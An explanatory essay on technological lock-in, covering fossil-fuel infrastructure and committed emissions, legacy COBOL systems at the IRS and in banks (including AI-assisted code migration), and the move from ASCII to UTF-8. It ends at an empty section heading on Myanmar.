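Coal, oil and gas still supplied roughly 80 per cent of the world's energy in 2016, according to *Carbon Lock-In* (Seto, Davis and colleagues, 2016), a review of research on why this is so hard to change. A railway gauge persists because every train has to match the track, but fossil fuels persist without a compatibility requirement of this kind. A country can replace its coal plants one at a time without anyone noticing a difference when they turn on a light.

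### How the parts support one another

In *Understanding carbon lock-in* (2000), the management scholar Gregory Unruh argued that fossil fuels persist because equipment, companies, professions, habits and laws developed together around them and now support one another. He called this combination a techno-institutional complex. His main examples are cars and electricity.

In 1885 the petrol engine looked like the least promising replacement for the horse. It was noisier, dirtier and more dangerous than steam or electric power. But petrol was a cheap by-product of making kerosene, and steam cars lost a source of water when towns closed their horse troughs. A petrol car's victory in an 1895 race also helped persuade the carmaker Ransom Olds to switch to petrol. Mass production then made petrol cars cheaper and better, and most makers of steam and electric cars went out of business.

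Much of the later support for cars came from institutions and other industries. The YMCA and car clubs set up schools for mechanics, and universities opened departments of highway engineering. Makers of cement, rubber and paving bricks lobbied the American government for roads. New roads encouraged more driving, which brought in more fuel tax, which paid for more roads.

Electricity had a similar cycle. Regulators approved new power plants, larger systems produced cheaper power, and people found new uses for it, so regulators had to approve more plants. Regulators also had good reason to prefer familiar equipment, since they could lose their jobs over a blackout.

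This history is believable, but Unruh did not test it or measure how strong any of the links were. Almost any successful industry has suppliers, training schools and lobbyists. He also said that carbon lock-in can delay a replacement but not prevent it, noting that lighting had moved from whale oil to gas and then to electricity, and freight from canals to railways and then to lorries.

### Three kinds of carbon lock-in

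Seto and colleagues, who include Unruh, divide carbon lock-in into infrastructural, institutional and behavioural kinds. Infrastructural lock-in comes from long-lived equipment, including pipelines and buildings that burn no fuel themselves. The table combines lifetimes from Seto and colleagues with the historical averages in *Committed emissions from existing energy infrastructure jeopardize 1.5 °C climate target* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2019).

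| What lasts | Typical lifetime |
|---|---|
| Cars | About 15 years |
| Power plants and industrial boilers | About 40 years, sometimes over 50 for coal plants |
| Buildings | 20–30 years in China, over 100 in Australia and New Zealand |
| Street layouts | Centuries |

An owner can replace a plant before it wears out, but the sunk cost of building it discourages this. Suppose a coal plant costs $35 to run for each megawatt-hour it produces, and a clean replacement would cost $60, including construction. Because the coal plant is already built, replacing it now would add $25 to the cost of each megawatt-hour. If the plant emits 0.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, a carbon tax of about $28 a tonne would make the two costs equal. Once the plant wears out, the owner compares $60 with the full cost of a new coal plant. If that is $75, the clean plant is cheaper even without a tax.

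Seto and colleagues cite estimates that early replacement could require a carbon price of up to $100 a tonne for coal plants and over $1,000 for petrol and diesel cars. The high figure for cars matters less than it seems to because most cars wear out within about 15 years anyway.

Institutional lock-in is different because people often create it on purpose. Companies that profit from the present rules spend some of that profit defending them. This can make change hard even when the equipment is old and the alternative is cheap.

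Behavioural lock-in comes from habits and social norms. In one study that Seto and colleagues describe, drivers who received a free bus pass for a month were still using the bus more often a month after it expired. Another study, of 14,000 people in Brussels, found that those who had recently moved house were more likely to apply for energy subsidies than those who had not moved for over three years. These results suggest that people change more easily when something has already disrupted their routine. But the evidence is thin. Reviewers of 77 studies of attempts to change how people travel judged fewer than a fifth to be methodologically strong, and the attempts reduced car use in only half of those.

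### Committed emissions

Committed emissions measure infrastructural lock-in. They are the carbon dioxide that existing equipment will release if it runs for its normal life. A 1-gigawatt coal plant that runs 60 per cent of the time produces 1,000 × 8,760 × 0.6 = 5.26 million megawatt-hours a year. At 0.9 tonnes per megawatt-hour, it emits about 4.7 million tonnes a year, or about 190 million tonnes over 40 years. If the owner closes it after 20 years, the total is about 95 million tonnes.

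Tong and colleagues estimated that the world's power plants, factories, vehicles and buildings as of 2018 would emit 658 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, over half of it from electricity and 41 per cent in China. Power plants that companies were planning or building would add 188 billion, for a total of 846 billion. At the time, people could emit another 420–580 billion tonnes and still have a 50 to 66 per cent chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C.

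The IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, made the same comparison in 2022 and got nearly the same totals, about 660 billion tonnes for existing equipment and 850 billion with planned plants included. The remaining budget has since shrunk much further. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) puts it at 150 billion tonnes, less than four years of emissions at the current rate. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026) puts it at 130 billion for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C.

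Owners have scrapped some equipment and built more since 2018, so the older equipment totals aren't exactly comparable with the newer budgets. But committed emissions would fit within 150 billion tonnes only if they had fallen by more than three-quarters, and nothing suggests that they have.

These totals depend on assumptions about how long plants last and how hard they run, so they are not forecasts. When Tong and colleagues varied those assumptions, their estimate for existing equipment ranged from 226 billion to 1,479 billion tonnes. *Current fossil fuel infrastructure does not yet commit us to 1.5°C warming*, a study from the same period, found a 64 per cent chance of staying below 1.5°C if owners retired everything at the end of its design life and replaced it with clean equipment. The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because the more hopeful one used a climate model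 and assumed a steady phase-out from the end of 2018, which did not happen.

Committed emissions are best understood as a measure of how much needs to be cut. Governments and owners can reduce them by cancelling planned plants, closing old ones early or running them less, as *Quantifying operational lifetimes for coal power plants under the Paris goals* emphasises for coal.

### Britain's exit from coal

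Britain opened one of the world's first public coal-fired power stations in London in 1882. Coal still supplied 39 per cent of the United Kingdom's electricity in 2012, but the country's last coal-fired station, Ratcliffe-on-Soar near Nottingham, closed on 30 September 2024. The table shows approximate generation in terawatt-hours (millions of megawatt-hours).

| Source | 2012 | 2015 | 2016 | 2023 |
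|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 143 | 76 | 31 | 4 |
| Gas | 100 | 100 | 143 | 102 |
| Renewables | 41 | 84 | 83 | 136 |
| Nuclear | 70 | 70 | 72 | 41 |
| All sources, including others | 364 | 339 | 339 | 293 |

Coal's decline had different causes at different times. Between 2012 and 2015, coal generation fell by 67 terawatt-hours (TWh). Renewable generation grew by 43 TWh, and total generation fell by 25 TWh, mainly because people used less electricity. Gas made no net contribution. In 2016, coal generation fell by another 45 TWh and gas generation rose by 43 TWh, so the change was almost entirely a switch from one fossil fuel to another. After 2016, renewables and lower demand replaced the rest of the coal, all of the extra gas and a good deal of nuclear power. Imports also rose, but by much less than coal fell.

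Carbon pricing had most of its effect in the middle of this period. In 2013 the government introduced a carbon tax on power plants on top of the European carbon price, and in April 2015 it raised the tax from about £10 to £18 a tonne. At £18, a coal plant emitting 0.9 tonnes per megawatt-hour paid about £16 per megawatt-hour in tax and a gas plant emitting 0.4 tonnes paid about £7, which gave gas an advantage of roughly £9.

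But the wholesale price of gas also fell, from about 50 pence a therm in 2014 to 35 pence in 2016, which cut the fuel cost of an efficient gas plant by around £10 per megawatt-hour. On these figures, the tax and the cheaper gas mattered about equally, and it is hard to say whether either would have been enough alone. The switch could happen within a year only because companies had built many gas plants in the 1990s, after the government privatised the electricity industry, and some of those plants had spare capacity.

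The coal plants were much easier to close because they were old. Most dated from the 1960s and early 1970s, so their owners had long since recovered the cost of building them. European air pollution rules also forced owners to choose between fitting expensive new equipment and closing by the end of 2015. Few wanted to make that investment in a 45-year-old plant that faced a rising carbon tax.

The institutions that once protected coal had also weakened. Britain's last deep coal mine closed in December 2015, and the country's power stations had relied heavily on imported coal for years. In November 2015 the government announced that it intended to end coal power by 2025, and it later moved the deadline to 2024. By then coal had few defenders left, which helped make the deadline believable, as with Sweden's switch to driving on the right.

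Other countries can't necessarily do the same. Tong and colleagues found that coal plants in China were 11 years old on average in 2018, compared with 33 in the European Union and 40 in the United States, so Chinese owners have more to lose from closing them. However, Ratcliffe stayed open for over 50 years, and Britain's coal emissions fell mainly because plants like it ran less. China could also cut emissions by running its plants less, long before they reach the end of their lives.

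Britain also still relies on fossil fuels. Gas supplied about a third of its electricity in 2023, and most homes use it for heating. Drax, once the country's largest coal plant, now burns imported wood pellets in four of its six original units. This electricity counts as renewable, though scientists dispute how much burning the pellets helps the climate.

### When increasing returns help the challenger

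In Arthur's model, increasing returns protect whichever technology gets ahead. Solar power shows how they can also help a newcomer. Each time the total number of solar panels ever made doubles, their price falls by roughly 20 per cent. Economists call this relationship a learning curve and write it as

cost = initial cost × (total output / initial output)^(−b)

where b is about 0.32 for a fall of 20 per cent, because 2^(−0.32) is about 0.8. The world had about 1 gigawatt of solar power in 2000 and over 2,000 gigawatts in 2024, which is about eleven doublings. The formula predicts that the price should have fallen to 0.8^11, or about 9 per cent, of what it was. The real fall was somewhat larger. A panel that cost over $100 per watt in the mid-1970s, in today's money, cost around 10 cents by 2025.

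The price of lithium-ion battery packs has also fallen, from over $1,000 per kilowatt-hour of storage in 2010 to little more than $100 in 2025. Cheaper batteries help solar power because they can store electricity from the afternoon for use in the evening. They are still a poor way to store electricity from summer for use in winter.

Coal power could not improve nearly as fast as a young energy industry. A young industry may need only a few good years to double its total output to date, but coal companies would have to build as many plants as the world has ever built. Unruh noted that steam turbine efficiency had levelled off near 36 per cent decades earlier. Plant operators also have to keep buying coal, which does not get steadily cheaper as the industry gains experience.

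Someone had to buy solar panels while they were still expensive. Early customers included space agencies, which had few other ways to power a satellite. Germany then created a much larger market with its renewable energy law of 2000, which guaranteed owners of new solar panels about 50 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for 20 years, far more than the electricity was worth at the time. According to Seto and colleagues, German support for renewables also created an industry that lobbied to keep that support. Traditional power companies tried to overturn the policy, and their failure gave investors more confidence.

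Liebowitz and Margolis expected a technology's owner to pay for early adoption like this, but nobody owned solar power in general. German electricity customers paid for much of the early learning, and buyers worldwide got cheaper panels, especially once Chinese factories expanded production. A private company could not have recovered that money.

Solar power could also use the existing grid, an advantage over a new keyboard or railway gauge. An inverter turns the direct current from the panels into the alternating current that the grid already carries, so customers don't have to replace their appliances or learn anything new. Electric cars have been harder to adopt because drivers need somewhere to charge them.

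The Global Carbon Project estimates that solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now meet two-thirds of the growth in world energy demand. It projects that fossil fuel emissions will fall by 0.4 per cent in 2026, partly because the conflict in Iran disrupted oil supplies. Coal emissions are still rising slightly. The newer technologies have slowed the growth of the fossil fuel system but have not yet shrunk it much.

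Solar power could eventually become an obstacle to newer technology too. Seto and colleagues point out that ordinary silicon panels may make it harder to attract research money and customers for perovskite, a newer material that could be cheaper and more efficient.

### Was it lock-in or just economics?

A sceptic could say that fossil fuels dominated because they were the best option available, not because of lock-in. Coal and oil hold a lot of energy, are easy to store and were far cheaper than solar power for most of the twentieth century. When solar power became cheap, people bought it.

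Unruh answered that people were not using many cleaner options that would already have saved them money. For example, a study by Britain's Department of Energy in 1980 found cost-effective ways to use 20 per cent less energy for the same economic output. After the country had made those savings, another study in 1990 found a further 20 per cent. Economists who assume that markets work well reply that such options must have hidden costs, such as managers' time. Unruh conceded that systematic research had not settled this dispute, which is much like the one over why employers did not retrain their typists on Dvorak.

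The sceptic is right about much of the history. Until scientists understood climate change, people had little reason to give up coal other than its smoke and the dangers of mining it. Even after that, much of the problem was that polluters did not pay for the damage. This is a market failure rather than lock-in, because people who could pollute for free would still burn too much coal even if switching cost nothing.

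But the price of solar power fell largely because people bought panels, so it was still high in 1990 partly because few people had bought them before. Large government subsidies in the 1980s might have made solar power cheap years earlier. David's objection to comparing keyboards only as they are today applies here too.

The delay is still not a clear case of remediable lock-in, because nobody in the 1980s could be sure that solar power would keep getting cheaper. Governments had also spent heavily on nuclear power, yet new reactors in the United States and France became more expensive as builders gained experience. A government that backed solar power in 1985 would have been making a good but uncertain bet.

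The stronger evidence for lock-in is that governments keep subsidising fossil fuels after the alternatives become affordable. Unruh cited a 1997 estimate that these subsidies came to $200 billion a year. The better explanation for them is that voters and companies have come to depend on cheap fuel, since coal's low price can't explain why a government would pay people to burn it.

### Gas plants for AI data centres

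AI has created new demand for long-lived power plants. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) cites a McKinsey estimate that data centres worldwide could need 171 to 219 gigawatts by 2030, up from about 60 in 2023, with AI accounting for around 70 per cent of the total. Wind and solar power will supply some of this, but many American developers have chosen gas because gas plants can run day and night.

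In August 2025 Louisiana's regulators allowed the utility Entergy to build three gas plants with a total capacity of 2.26 gigawatts, mainly to serve a large data centre for Meta. Meta's contract lasts 15 years, but gas plants usually run for 30 years or more. If the new plants run 60 per cent of the time and emit 0.37 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, they will release about 4.4 million tonnes a year. That adds up to about 66 million tonnes during the contract, and another 66 million if the plants keep running at that rate for 15 years afterwards.

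An even larger project is planned for Homer City, Pennsylvania, where a coal plant closed in 2023. In 2025, developers announced a gas plant of about 4.4 gigawatts there to supply data centres. The old plant's connections to the grid are a large part of the site's appeal. Like the towns at the rapids, the site has kept its purpose after losing its original business.

The US government has also kept old plants running. In May 2025 the Department of Energy ordered the 1.4-gigawatt J. H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan to stay open just before it was due to close. It did the same for two units at Eddystone in Pennsylvania, which burn gas or oil and total 760 megawatts. It renewed both orders into 2026. The department said it was worried about power shortages, a concern that data centres only partly explain.

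The new plants are probably the more serious commitment. The emergency orders last 90 days at a time, and most of the plants they cover are about 50 years old or more. A new gas plant has loans to repay, and its owners will want to keep it open. If solar power and batteries continue to get cheaper, it may still run less than its owners expect, as Britain's coal plants did when gas and wind undercut them.

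In Louisiana, the AI chips will probably need replacing after about five years, and Meta can leave after 15 years. If Meta leaves and no other large customer replaces it, Entergy's remaining customers could have to pay whatever is still owed on the plants.

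## Old software in governments and banks

Software does not wear out as a coal plant does, so there is no natural time to replace it, and an organisation can keep moving the same program to new machines. The US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), has state-of-the-art hardware, according to its *Modernizing tax processing systems*, but many of its programs use very old languages. Some of its systems date from the 1960s.

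### Why programs outlive their machines

A backward-compatible computer system can accept programs and data from the system it replaces. IBM's current mainframes, the large central computers that many banks and governments use, can still run programs written for the System/360 of 1964. Many of these programs are in COBOL, a business language that a committee designed in 1959. Others are in assembly language, which spells out individual instructions for one family of processors.

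A program that is several decades old may be the only complete record of an organisation's rules. Suppose a bank's software charges no fee on accounts that three branches opened before 1974. The programmer may have been following a law, keeping a promise made during a merger or working around a fault in another program. The code shows what the rule is but not why it exists, so nobody knows whether the bank can safely remove it.

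Other systems also come to depend on the old one. On the 2018 tax filing deadline, a fault in an 18-month-old piece of hardware took the IRS's main file of taxpayer accounts offline. IEEE Spectrum's *IRS Warned Congress of “Catastrophic System Failure”* explains that online payments and almost all the agency's other services failed too, because they needed data from that file. Anyone who replaces the old system has to keep all those connections working.

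Managers have good reason to fear a failed replacement. In March 2010 the health department of Queensland, Australia, moved about 78,000 staff to a new payroll system, partly because the supplier no longer supported the old one. The department's pay rules had some 24,000 combinations. The new system underpaid some people, overpaid some and did not pay others at all. The original contract for the payroll work was worth about A$6 million, but the state later put the cost of fixing and running the system at about A$1.2 billion over eight years.

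Waiting to replace an old system is also risky, because the people who understand it retire. The IRS reports in its *Capital Investment Plan* that new staff increasingly don't know its old programming languages and data structures, and that the employees who do are eligible to retire.

### The Individual Master File

The Individual Master File, which failed in 2018, holds the tax accounts of individual Americans. Tax Notes' *The Modernization Program That Would Not Die* (2025) describes how IRS workers at ten service centres began copying paper returns onto magnetic tape in the 1960s and sending the tapes to a national computer centre. The centre updated the accounts in large batches. This suited tape, which a computer has to read in order, but not an employee who needed to correct one account immediately. IRS departments built their own systems around the file, and these often held the same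 taxpayer's data in different formats.

The IRS has been trying to replace the file since the 1970s. The table combines dates and costs from Government Executive's *Road to Perdition* (2004), the Congressional Research Service's *The IRS Technology Modernization Program* (2024) and *IRS Is Developing a New Modernization Framework* (2025) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

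| Attempt | Outcome | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1970s replacement | President Carter suspended it in 1978 over privacy concerns | Unknown |
| Second attempt, 1985–1995 | Congress halted it with almost nothing to show | $2 billion or more |
| Customer Account Data Engine (CADE), from about 1999 | Due in late 2001; the IRS gave up on it in 2009 | Originally estimated at $66 million |
| CADE 2, from 2009 | Part of the new system is in use | $2 billion by September 2024 |

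Estimates of the second attempt's cost differ. Government Executive's *Crashing Computers* (1997) put it at $3.4 billion, while the trade magazine FCW (2016) reported that IRS officials had admitted to spending $4 billion on systems that did not work. Some of the difference probably comes from counting different years and projects.

CADE had processed about 15 million returns by 2008, but it never took over the whole file. In *Cost and Schedule Performance of Selected IRS Investments* (2021), GAO found that the IRS had revised the goals of its successor, CADE 2, seven times between 2016 and 2019. One major milestone had slipped from 2014 to 2023, and the IRS now planned to replace only the file's core functions.

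Replacing the file also competes with tax collection for money and time. By September 2022 the IRS had suspended two projects needed to retire the file. According to the Congressional Research Service, suspending projects let the agency move $400 million to taxpayer services, where it helped pay to clear a backlog of paper returns. The IRS later put off switching to a new processing engine until after the 2025 filing season, a delay that could have cost up to $70 million, according to Government Executive's *IRS delay on key system could cost up to $70 million* (2024).

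The new engine has been running since mid-2025, so this attempt has achieved more than the earlier ones. But the IRS is still converting other parts of the file from assembly language to Java, a newer and much more common language. It had planned to finish in the 2028 fiscal year, but paused its modernisation programmes in March 2025 to reconsider its priorities. It also lost 31 per cent of its IT staff that year, according to Government Executive's *IRS lacks transparent plans to leverage tech* (2026).

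Replacing the file is hard to justify by lower running costs alone. In fiscal year 2025, the IRS spent about $98 million operating and maintaining its tax account systems. That figure covers this file and several other systems, but not the mainframes. Even if CADE 2 had eliminated all of that cost, the $2 billion would have taken about 20 years to recover. The better argument is that a newer system would be easier to change when Congress changes the tax law, and less likely to fail when the last experts leave.

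Sam Corcos, a Treasury adviser, said in March 2025 that companies typically make this kind of move in a few years for perhaps a few hundred million dollars. If he is right, the file is a good candidate for remediable lock-in, since a better option was known and attainable. But few companies process over 160 million people's accounts under rules that a legislature keeps rewriting. The agency has also spent billions on the move without completing it, so it is hard to call the option attainable, though better management might have made a difference.

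### How much old software is there?

In July 2025, GAO's latest review of the government's most critical old systems identified 11 that most need modernising. GAO's Kevin Walsh discussed them in a podcast, *Which Critical Government IT Systems Are Most In Need of Modernization?* (2025). Eight of the 11 use old languages such as COBOL or assembly, and seven have known security weaknesses. Agencies had finished modernising only three of the ten systems on a similar GAO list from 2019. FedScoop's *The GAO flagged 10 ‘critical’ legacy IT systems* lists the other seven as 23 to 59 years old.

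The federal government spends more than $100 billion a year on IT, about 80 per cent of it on operating and maintaining existing systems. That share includes new systems as well as old ones, though people often quote it as the cost of old software. The ten systems on the 2019 list cost about $337 million a year to run, according to GAO's *Agencies Need to Continue Addressing Critical Legacy Systems* (2023). This is less than half of one per cent of the roughly $80 billion spent on operating and maintaining all existing systems.

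Worldwide totals for COBOL are much less reliable. The most common figure is 220 billion lines, which Reuters published in 2017. It is close to the research firm Gartner's 1997 estimate of just over 200 billion. Gartner also thought programmers were adding 5 billion lines a year, which would have brought the total to about 300 billion by 2017. In 2022 a survey commissioned by Micro Focus, a company that sells COBOL tools, produced a total of 775 to 850 billion lines, though the amount of COBOL surely did not quadruple in five years. None of these figures comes from a count, since most of the code is private.

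Claims about banks have similar problems. 24matins' *OpenAI veut aider les banques à tourner la page du COBOL* (2026) attributes to OpenAI the claim that nearly 40 per cent of the world's banks still rely on COBOL. Reuters reported in 2017 that 43 per cent of banking systems were built on it. The newer figure may be a rounded version of the older one, with "systems" changed to "banks".

### The Year 2000 repair

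Programmers in the 1960s and 1970s often stored years as two digits, because memory was expensive and the "19" seemed obvious. In 2000, a program that did this would calculate the age of someone born in 1935 by subtracting 35 from 00, and get −35. Alan Greenspan, who wrote such programs long before he chaired the Federal Reserve, told Congress in 1998, "I'm one of the culprits who created this problem." Some faults appeared before 2000. In 1997, a grocer in Michigan sued the supplier of its tills because the tills crashed when customers used cards that expired in 2000.

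The thorough repair was to store all four digits, but that meant changing every program that used the data. A cheaper repair, called windowing, left the data alone and changed the program to assign a century to each two-digit year. For example, a program might treat 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019, and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. This worked until the end of 2019, after which the program read 2020 as 1920. Other programs set the boundary later. Microsoft Excel long interpreted 29 as 2029 but 30 as 1930. Windowing is reasonable for a system that will be replaced before it reaches the boundary, but the original programmers had also expected somebody to replace their work before 2000.

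Gartner forecast that the repairs would cost $300 billion to $600 billion worldwide. The US Commerce Department estimated the American total at about $100 billion, of which the federal government spent roughly $8.5 billion. These totals include the cost of some new systems that organisations would have bought within a few years anyway.

Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and people still argue about whether the repairs were necessary. Sceptics point out that Italy and South Korea started late and spent much less, and also had few serious failures. Defenders reply that those countries relied less on old custom-built software and benefited from repairs that international suppliers had already made. The fault could do harm where people missed it. In Sheffield, England, more than 150 pregnant women were wrongly told they had a low risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome because a hospital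 computer had miscalculated their ages.

Each side is probably right about some systems. Banks and tax agencies constantly calculate with dates, so they had to fix the fault, but many organisations also paid to check equipment that hardly used dates. Nobody can say how much of the total spending was wasted without knowing what would have failed without the repairs.

The Year 2000 repair succeeded while the IRS's attempts at replacement kept failing, partly because nobody could postpone the deadline. Sweden needed a law to convince people that it would change sides of the road on the planned date, but nobody doubted when 2000 would arrive. The repair was also a much smaller job than a replacement, because programmers only had to find and correct the dates and could leave the other rules alone even if nobody understood them. Many organisations corrected their two-digit years but kept the same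 COBOL programs, which were now in better condition.

### Has AI changed the economics?

AI can now do much of the work of translating old code. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that its newest models mostly passed the company's own COBOL tests. Smith (2026), in *OpenAI Puts COBOL Migration to the Test*, points out that the new program must also preserve the old program's business rules, exact arithmetic and behaviour.

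Most of the impressive numbers come from companies with something to sell or a project to defend. The Brazilian bank Itaú and its contractor GFT say AI agents cut the time needed to move overnight processing jobs off a mainframe by up to 70 per cent. But IT Finanzmagazin's *GFT und Itaú Unibanco* (2026) notes that they did not disclose how long the work took before or how many jobs they had moved. Cisco plans to replace nearly all of its old code within two years and has given an engineer an unlimited AI budget to do it, according to PYMNTS's *2 Engineers, Unlimited Tokens and Cisco’s 98% Rewrite* (2026).

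Google has published more detail about a migration of its own. Its advertising software stored identification numbers in 32 bits and was running out of them, much as older programs had run out of two-digit years. Over twelve months, three developers carried out 39 migrations with 595 code changes, and AI generated 74 per cent of the changes. The developers estimated that the work took half as long as it would have by hand.

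That estimate could be wrong, because programmers are poor judges of how much time AI saves them. In a randomised trial in early 2025, the research organisation METR found that experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20 per cent faster when it had made them 19 per cent slower. AI tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but the programmers' misjudgement is still a good reason to prefer measured times to people's impressions.

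AI can also help programmers understand old code before they replace it. Morgan Stanley built a tool that turns old code into plain-English descriptions, which its programmers use to write the new version. In 2025 the bank said the tool had reviewed 9 million lines in about five months and saved 280,000 hours, or about 31 hours per thousand lines. This is again the bank's own figure, but it suggests that reading old code had been a large part of the cost of replacing it.

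A description of the code still doesn't explain why its rules exist. An AI-generated description can show that the bank in the earlier example charges no fee on certain accounts from before 1974. If the reason was a promise made in a merger, the evidence may be in a filing cabinet or a retired manager's memory. Without that evidence, the safe choice is to copy the rule into the new language. Schieferdecker (2026), in *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, argues that as AI takes over more of the coding, engineers will spend more of their time stating what a system is for and checking that it serves that purpose. Engineers working on old software first have to find out what its purpose was.

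Checking the new program is easier in one respect, because the old one supplies the right answers. An AI agent can run both on the same inputs and correct the new one until their outputs match. *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration* (Lingamneni, 2026) applies this method to three COBOL programs of 430 to 4,114 lines. The Java versions gave the same output as the originals in every accepted test. For the program most like a real business system, the tests covered 91.9 per cent of the branches (the alternative routes that code can take at each decision), leaving about one in twelve untested.

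Even complete branch coverage would not prove that two programs behave identically. A program with 30 independent yes-or-no decisions has 60 branches, and two tests could cover them all, one with every answer yes and one with every answer no. But the answers can combine in 2^30 ways, or about a billion, and a fault may appear in only a few of them.

Small differences in arithmetic can also add up. COBOL normally drops fractions of a cent unless the programmer tells it to round. If interest comes to 18.6 cents, the old program pays 18 cents, while a translation that rounds pays 19. Across 100 million accounts, about half the payments would be a cent too high, or roughly $500,000 in total. A good test would catch this error, but a large system has thousands of such details. Some may be mistakes that other programs already correct for, so fixing one could cause a new fault elsewhere.

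AI's effect on the economics of replacement therefore depends on which costs it reduces. Suppose a replacement costs $100 million, with $20 million for translating the code, $30 million for understanding its rules, and $50 million for testing and switching over. If AI made translation free, the total would fall only to $80 million. If it also halved the other costs, the total would fall to $40 million, and many replacements that had been too expensive would become worthwhile. Morgan Stanley's and Lingamneni's results suggest that AI is starting to reduce these other costs too. It is unclear by how much, because nobody seems to have published independent measurements of the time, cost and errors in replacing an entire tax or banking system.

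IRS leaders want to use AI to convert old code, and in 2025 they set a goal of finishing most of the modernisation within two years. The agency has used AI tools to improve some of its new Java code. But in an article that Government Executive carried in April 2026, one IRS employee told the news site Nextgov/FCW that managers were "shoving AI at us" before the staff had the right tools.

AI also makes it easier to keep old systems. A model that can read COBOL can help maintain systems written in it after the experts retire, which removes one of the main reasons to replace them. AI can also transfer data between old and new systems, which some bank employees still do by reading balances from decades-old terminals and typing them into newer web forms. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Hands Banks a Shortcut Around Billion-Dollar Core Rewrites* (2026) describes AI as an alternative both to replacing such systems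 and to connecting them one by one. A bank that uses AI this way could reasonably keep its old software for another twenty years.

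## Character encodings from ASCII to Unicode

Computers today store nearly all text in a different code from the one they used in 1990, yet most people never noticed the change. It went smoothly because the new code, UTF-8, contains the old one, ASCII. The original choice of ASCII still influences what people pay to use AI in Odia or Khmer.

### A code for English

A computer stores text as numbers, so it needs a list that gives each character a number. Early manufacturers used different lists, so an "a" from one machine could appear as an "m" on another. NIST's *Code for Information Interchange* describes how an American committee started work on a common list in 1961 and had settled on 128 characters by 1967. This list was ASCII, the American Standard Code for Information Interchange. It has 95 printable characters and 33 control codes for tasks such as starting a new line. Capital A is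 number 65.

ASCII is limited to 128 characters because it uses seven binary digits, or bits, for each one, and 2^7 = 128. The committee that designed it considered using eight, but the extra bit would have made every message more expensive to send. In 1968 the US government, then the largest buyer of computers, adopted ASCII as a federal standard. NIST thinks this was probably the main reason ASCII spread. IBM's rival code, EBCDIC, is still used on the company's mainframes.

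ASCII suited English, but it had no é or ü, let alone Arabic, Thai or Chinese characters.

### Workarounds and garbled text

Some countries replaced symbols they thought they could do without. Britain's version of ASCII had £ in place of #, and Germany's had Ä and Ü in place of square brackets. This was awkward for German programmers, who saw x[1] as xÄ1Ü.

Once computers handled text in eight-bit bytes, they had room for another 128 characters. Manufacturers and standards bodies filled this space differently for each region, producing lists known as code pages. Number 233 was é in Western Europe, й on Russian Windows computers and ι in Greece. A Russian reader could therefore see "café" as "cafй", and a writer could not easily use French and Russian in the same document.

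Japanese needs thousands of characters, so its encodings used two bytes for most of them. Several incompatible encodings emerged, and text read with the wrong one turned into gibberish. The Japanese word for this, *mojibake*, has passed into English. In one of these encodings, Shift JIS, the second byte of 表 ("table") is the same as ASCII's backslash. Many programs treat a backslash as an instruction, so a program written for English could mangle the word.

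### Unicode and UTF-8

In 1987 Joe Becker of Xerox and Lee Collins and Mark Davis of Apple began planning a single list of characters for all the world's writing, which became Unicode. Becker's 1988 proposal gave each character a 16-bit number, which allowed 65,536 characters. He thought modern publications used far fewer than 16,384. The Unicode Consortium published the first version in 1991, but by 1996 it had to expand the standard to make room for over a million characters. Unicode 17, released in 2025, contains 159,801.

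Unicode's numbers can be stored in more than one way. Using two bytes for every character would have doubled the size of English files and caused errors in programs written for ASCII. Ken Thompson and Rob Pike of Bell Labs designed a better method, UTF-8, in September 1992, after an industry group asked them to review its own proposal. Pike (2003), in *UTF-8 history*, recalls Thompson working it out on a placemat in a New Jersey diner. Their operating system, Plan 9, was using it by the end of that week.

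UTF-8 uses one to four bytes for each character. The table gives the character numbers and final bytes in hexadecimal, a base-16 notation that writes each byte as two digits.

| Character | Unicode number | Number in binary | UTF-8 bytes in binary | UTF-8 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 41 | 1000001 | **0**1000001 | 41 |
| é | E9 | 00011 101001 | **110**00011 **10**101001 | C3 A9 |
| ก (Thai) | 0E01 | 0000 111000 000001 | **1110**0000 **10**111000 **10**000001 | E0 B8 81 |

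The bits in bold are markers. A byte that starts with 0 is a whole character, 110 starts a two-byte character, and 1110 starts a three-byte one. Every later byte of a character starts with 10. The other bits hold the character's number, with zeros at the front if needed.

Unicode kept ASCII's numbers for its first 128 characters, and computers usually stored ASCII's seven bits in a byte with a 0 in front. UTF-8 stores them the same way, so every such ASCII file, even one from 1970, was already valid UTF-8. Many old programs could also handle new text. In UTF-8, every byte of the Thai letter ก starts with a 1, so no program can mistake part of it for a backslash. A developer on the mailing list of TUHS, a Unix history group, called this brilliant, but also "just part of what you do as an engineer".

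Backward compatibility removes most of the newcomer's disadvantage in Arthur's model. If users of the new technology C could exchange text with A's 1,000 users, C would need a base payoff of just over 10, instead of just over 110, to win its first R adopter.

The next table shows UTF-8's share of the web, using figures from W3C's *Who uses Unicode?* and W3Techs' *Usage statistics of character encodings for websites* (2026).

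| Date | Share using UTF-8 |
|---|---|
| January 2012 | About 80% |
| January 2016 | 86% |
| January 2021 | 96.1% |
| January 2023 | 97.9% |
| August 2026 | 99.0% |

The first figure is from Google's sample of several billion pages, while the later ones come from surveys of websites, so they are only roughly comparable. Google's figure also includes pages that contained only ASCII, which made up about 16 per cent of the web. ASCII text is already valid UTF-8, so the owners of those pages did not have to convert them.

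Everyone else had to convert their pages, but browsers could read both old and new encodings, so each site could convert when it liked and no government had to set a date. Even so, UTF-8 did not become the web's most common encoding until 2008, sixteen years after it was designed.

Some early adopters of Unicode did worse than those who waited. Windows and the programming language Java adopted it when 65,536 characters still seemed enough, and both still use 16-bit units internally. Most emoji need two of these units, so some programs count one smiley as two characters.

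### Myanmar's switch without compatibility

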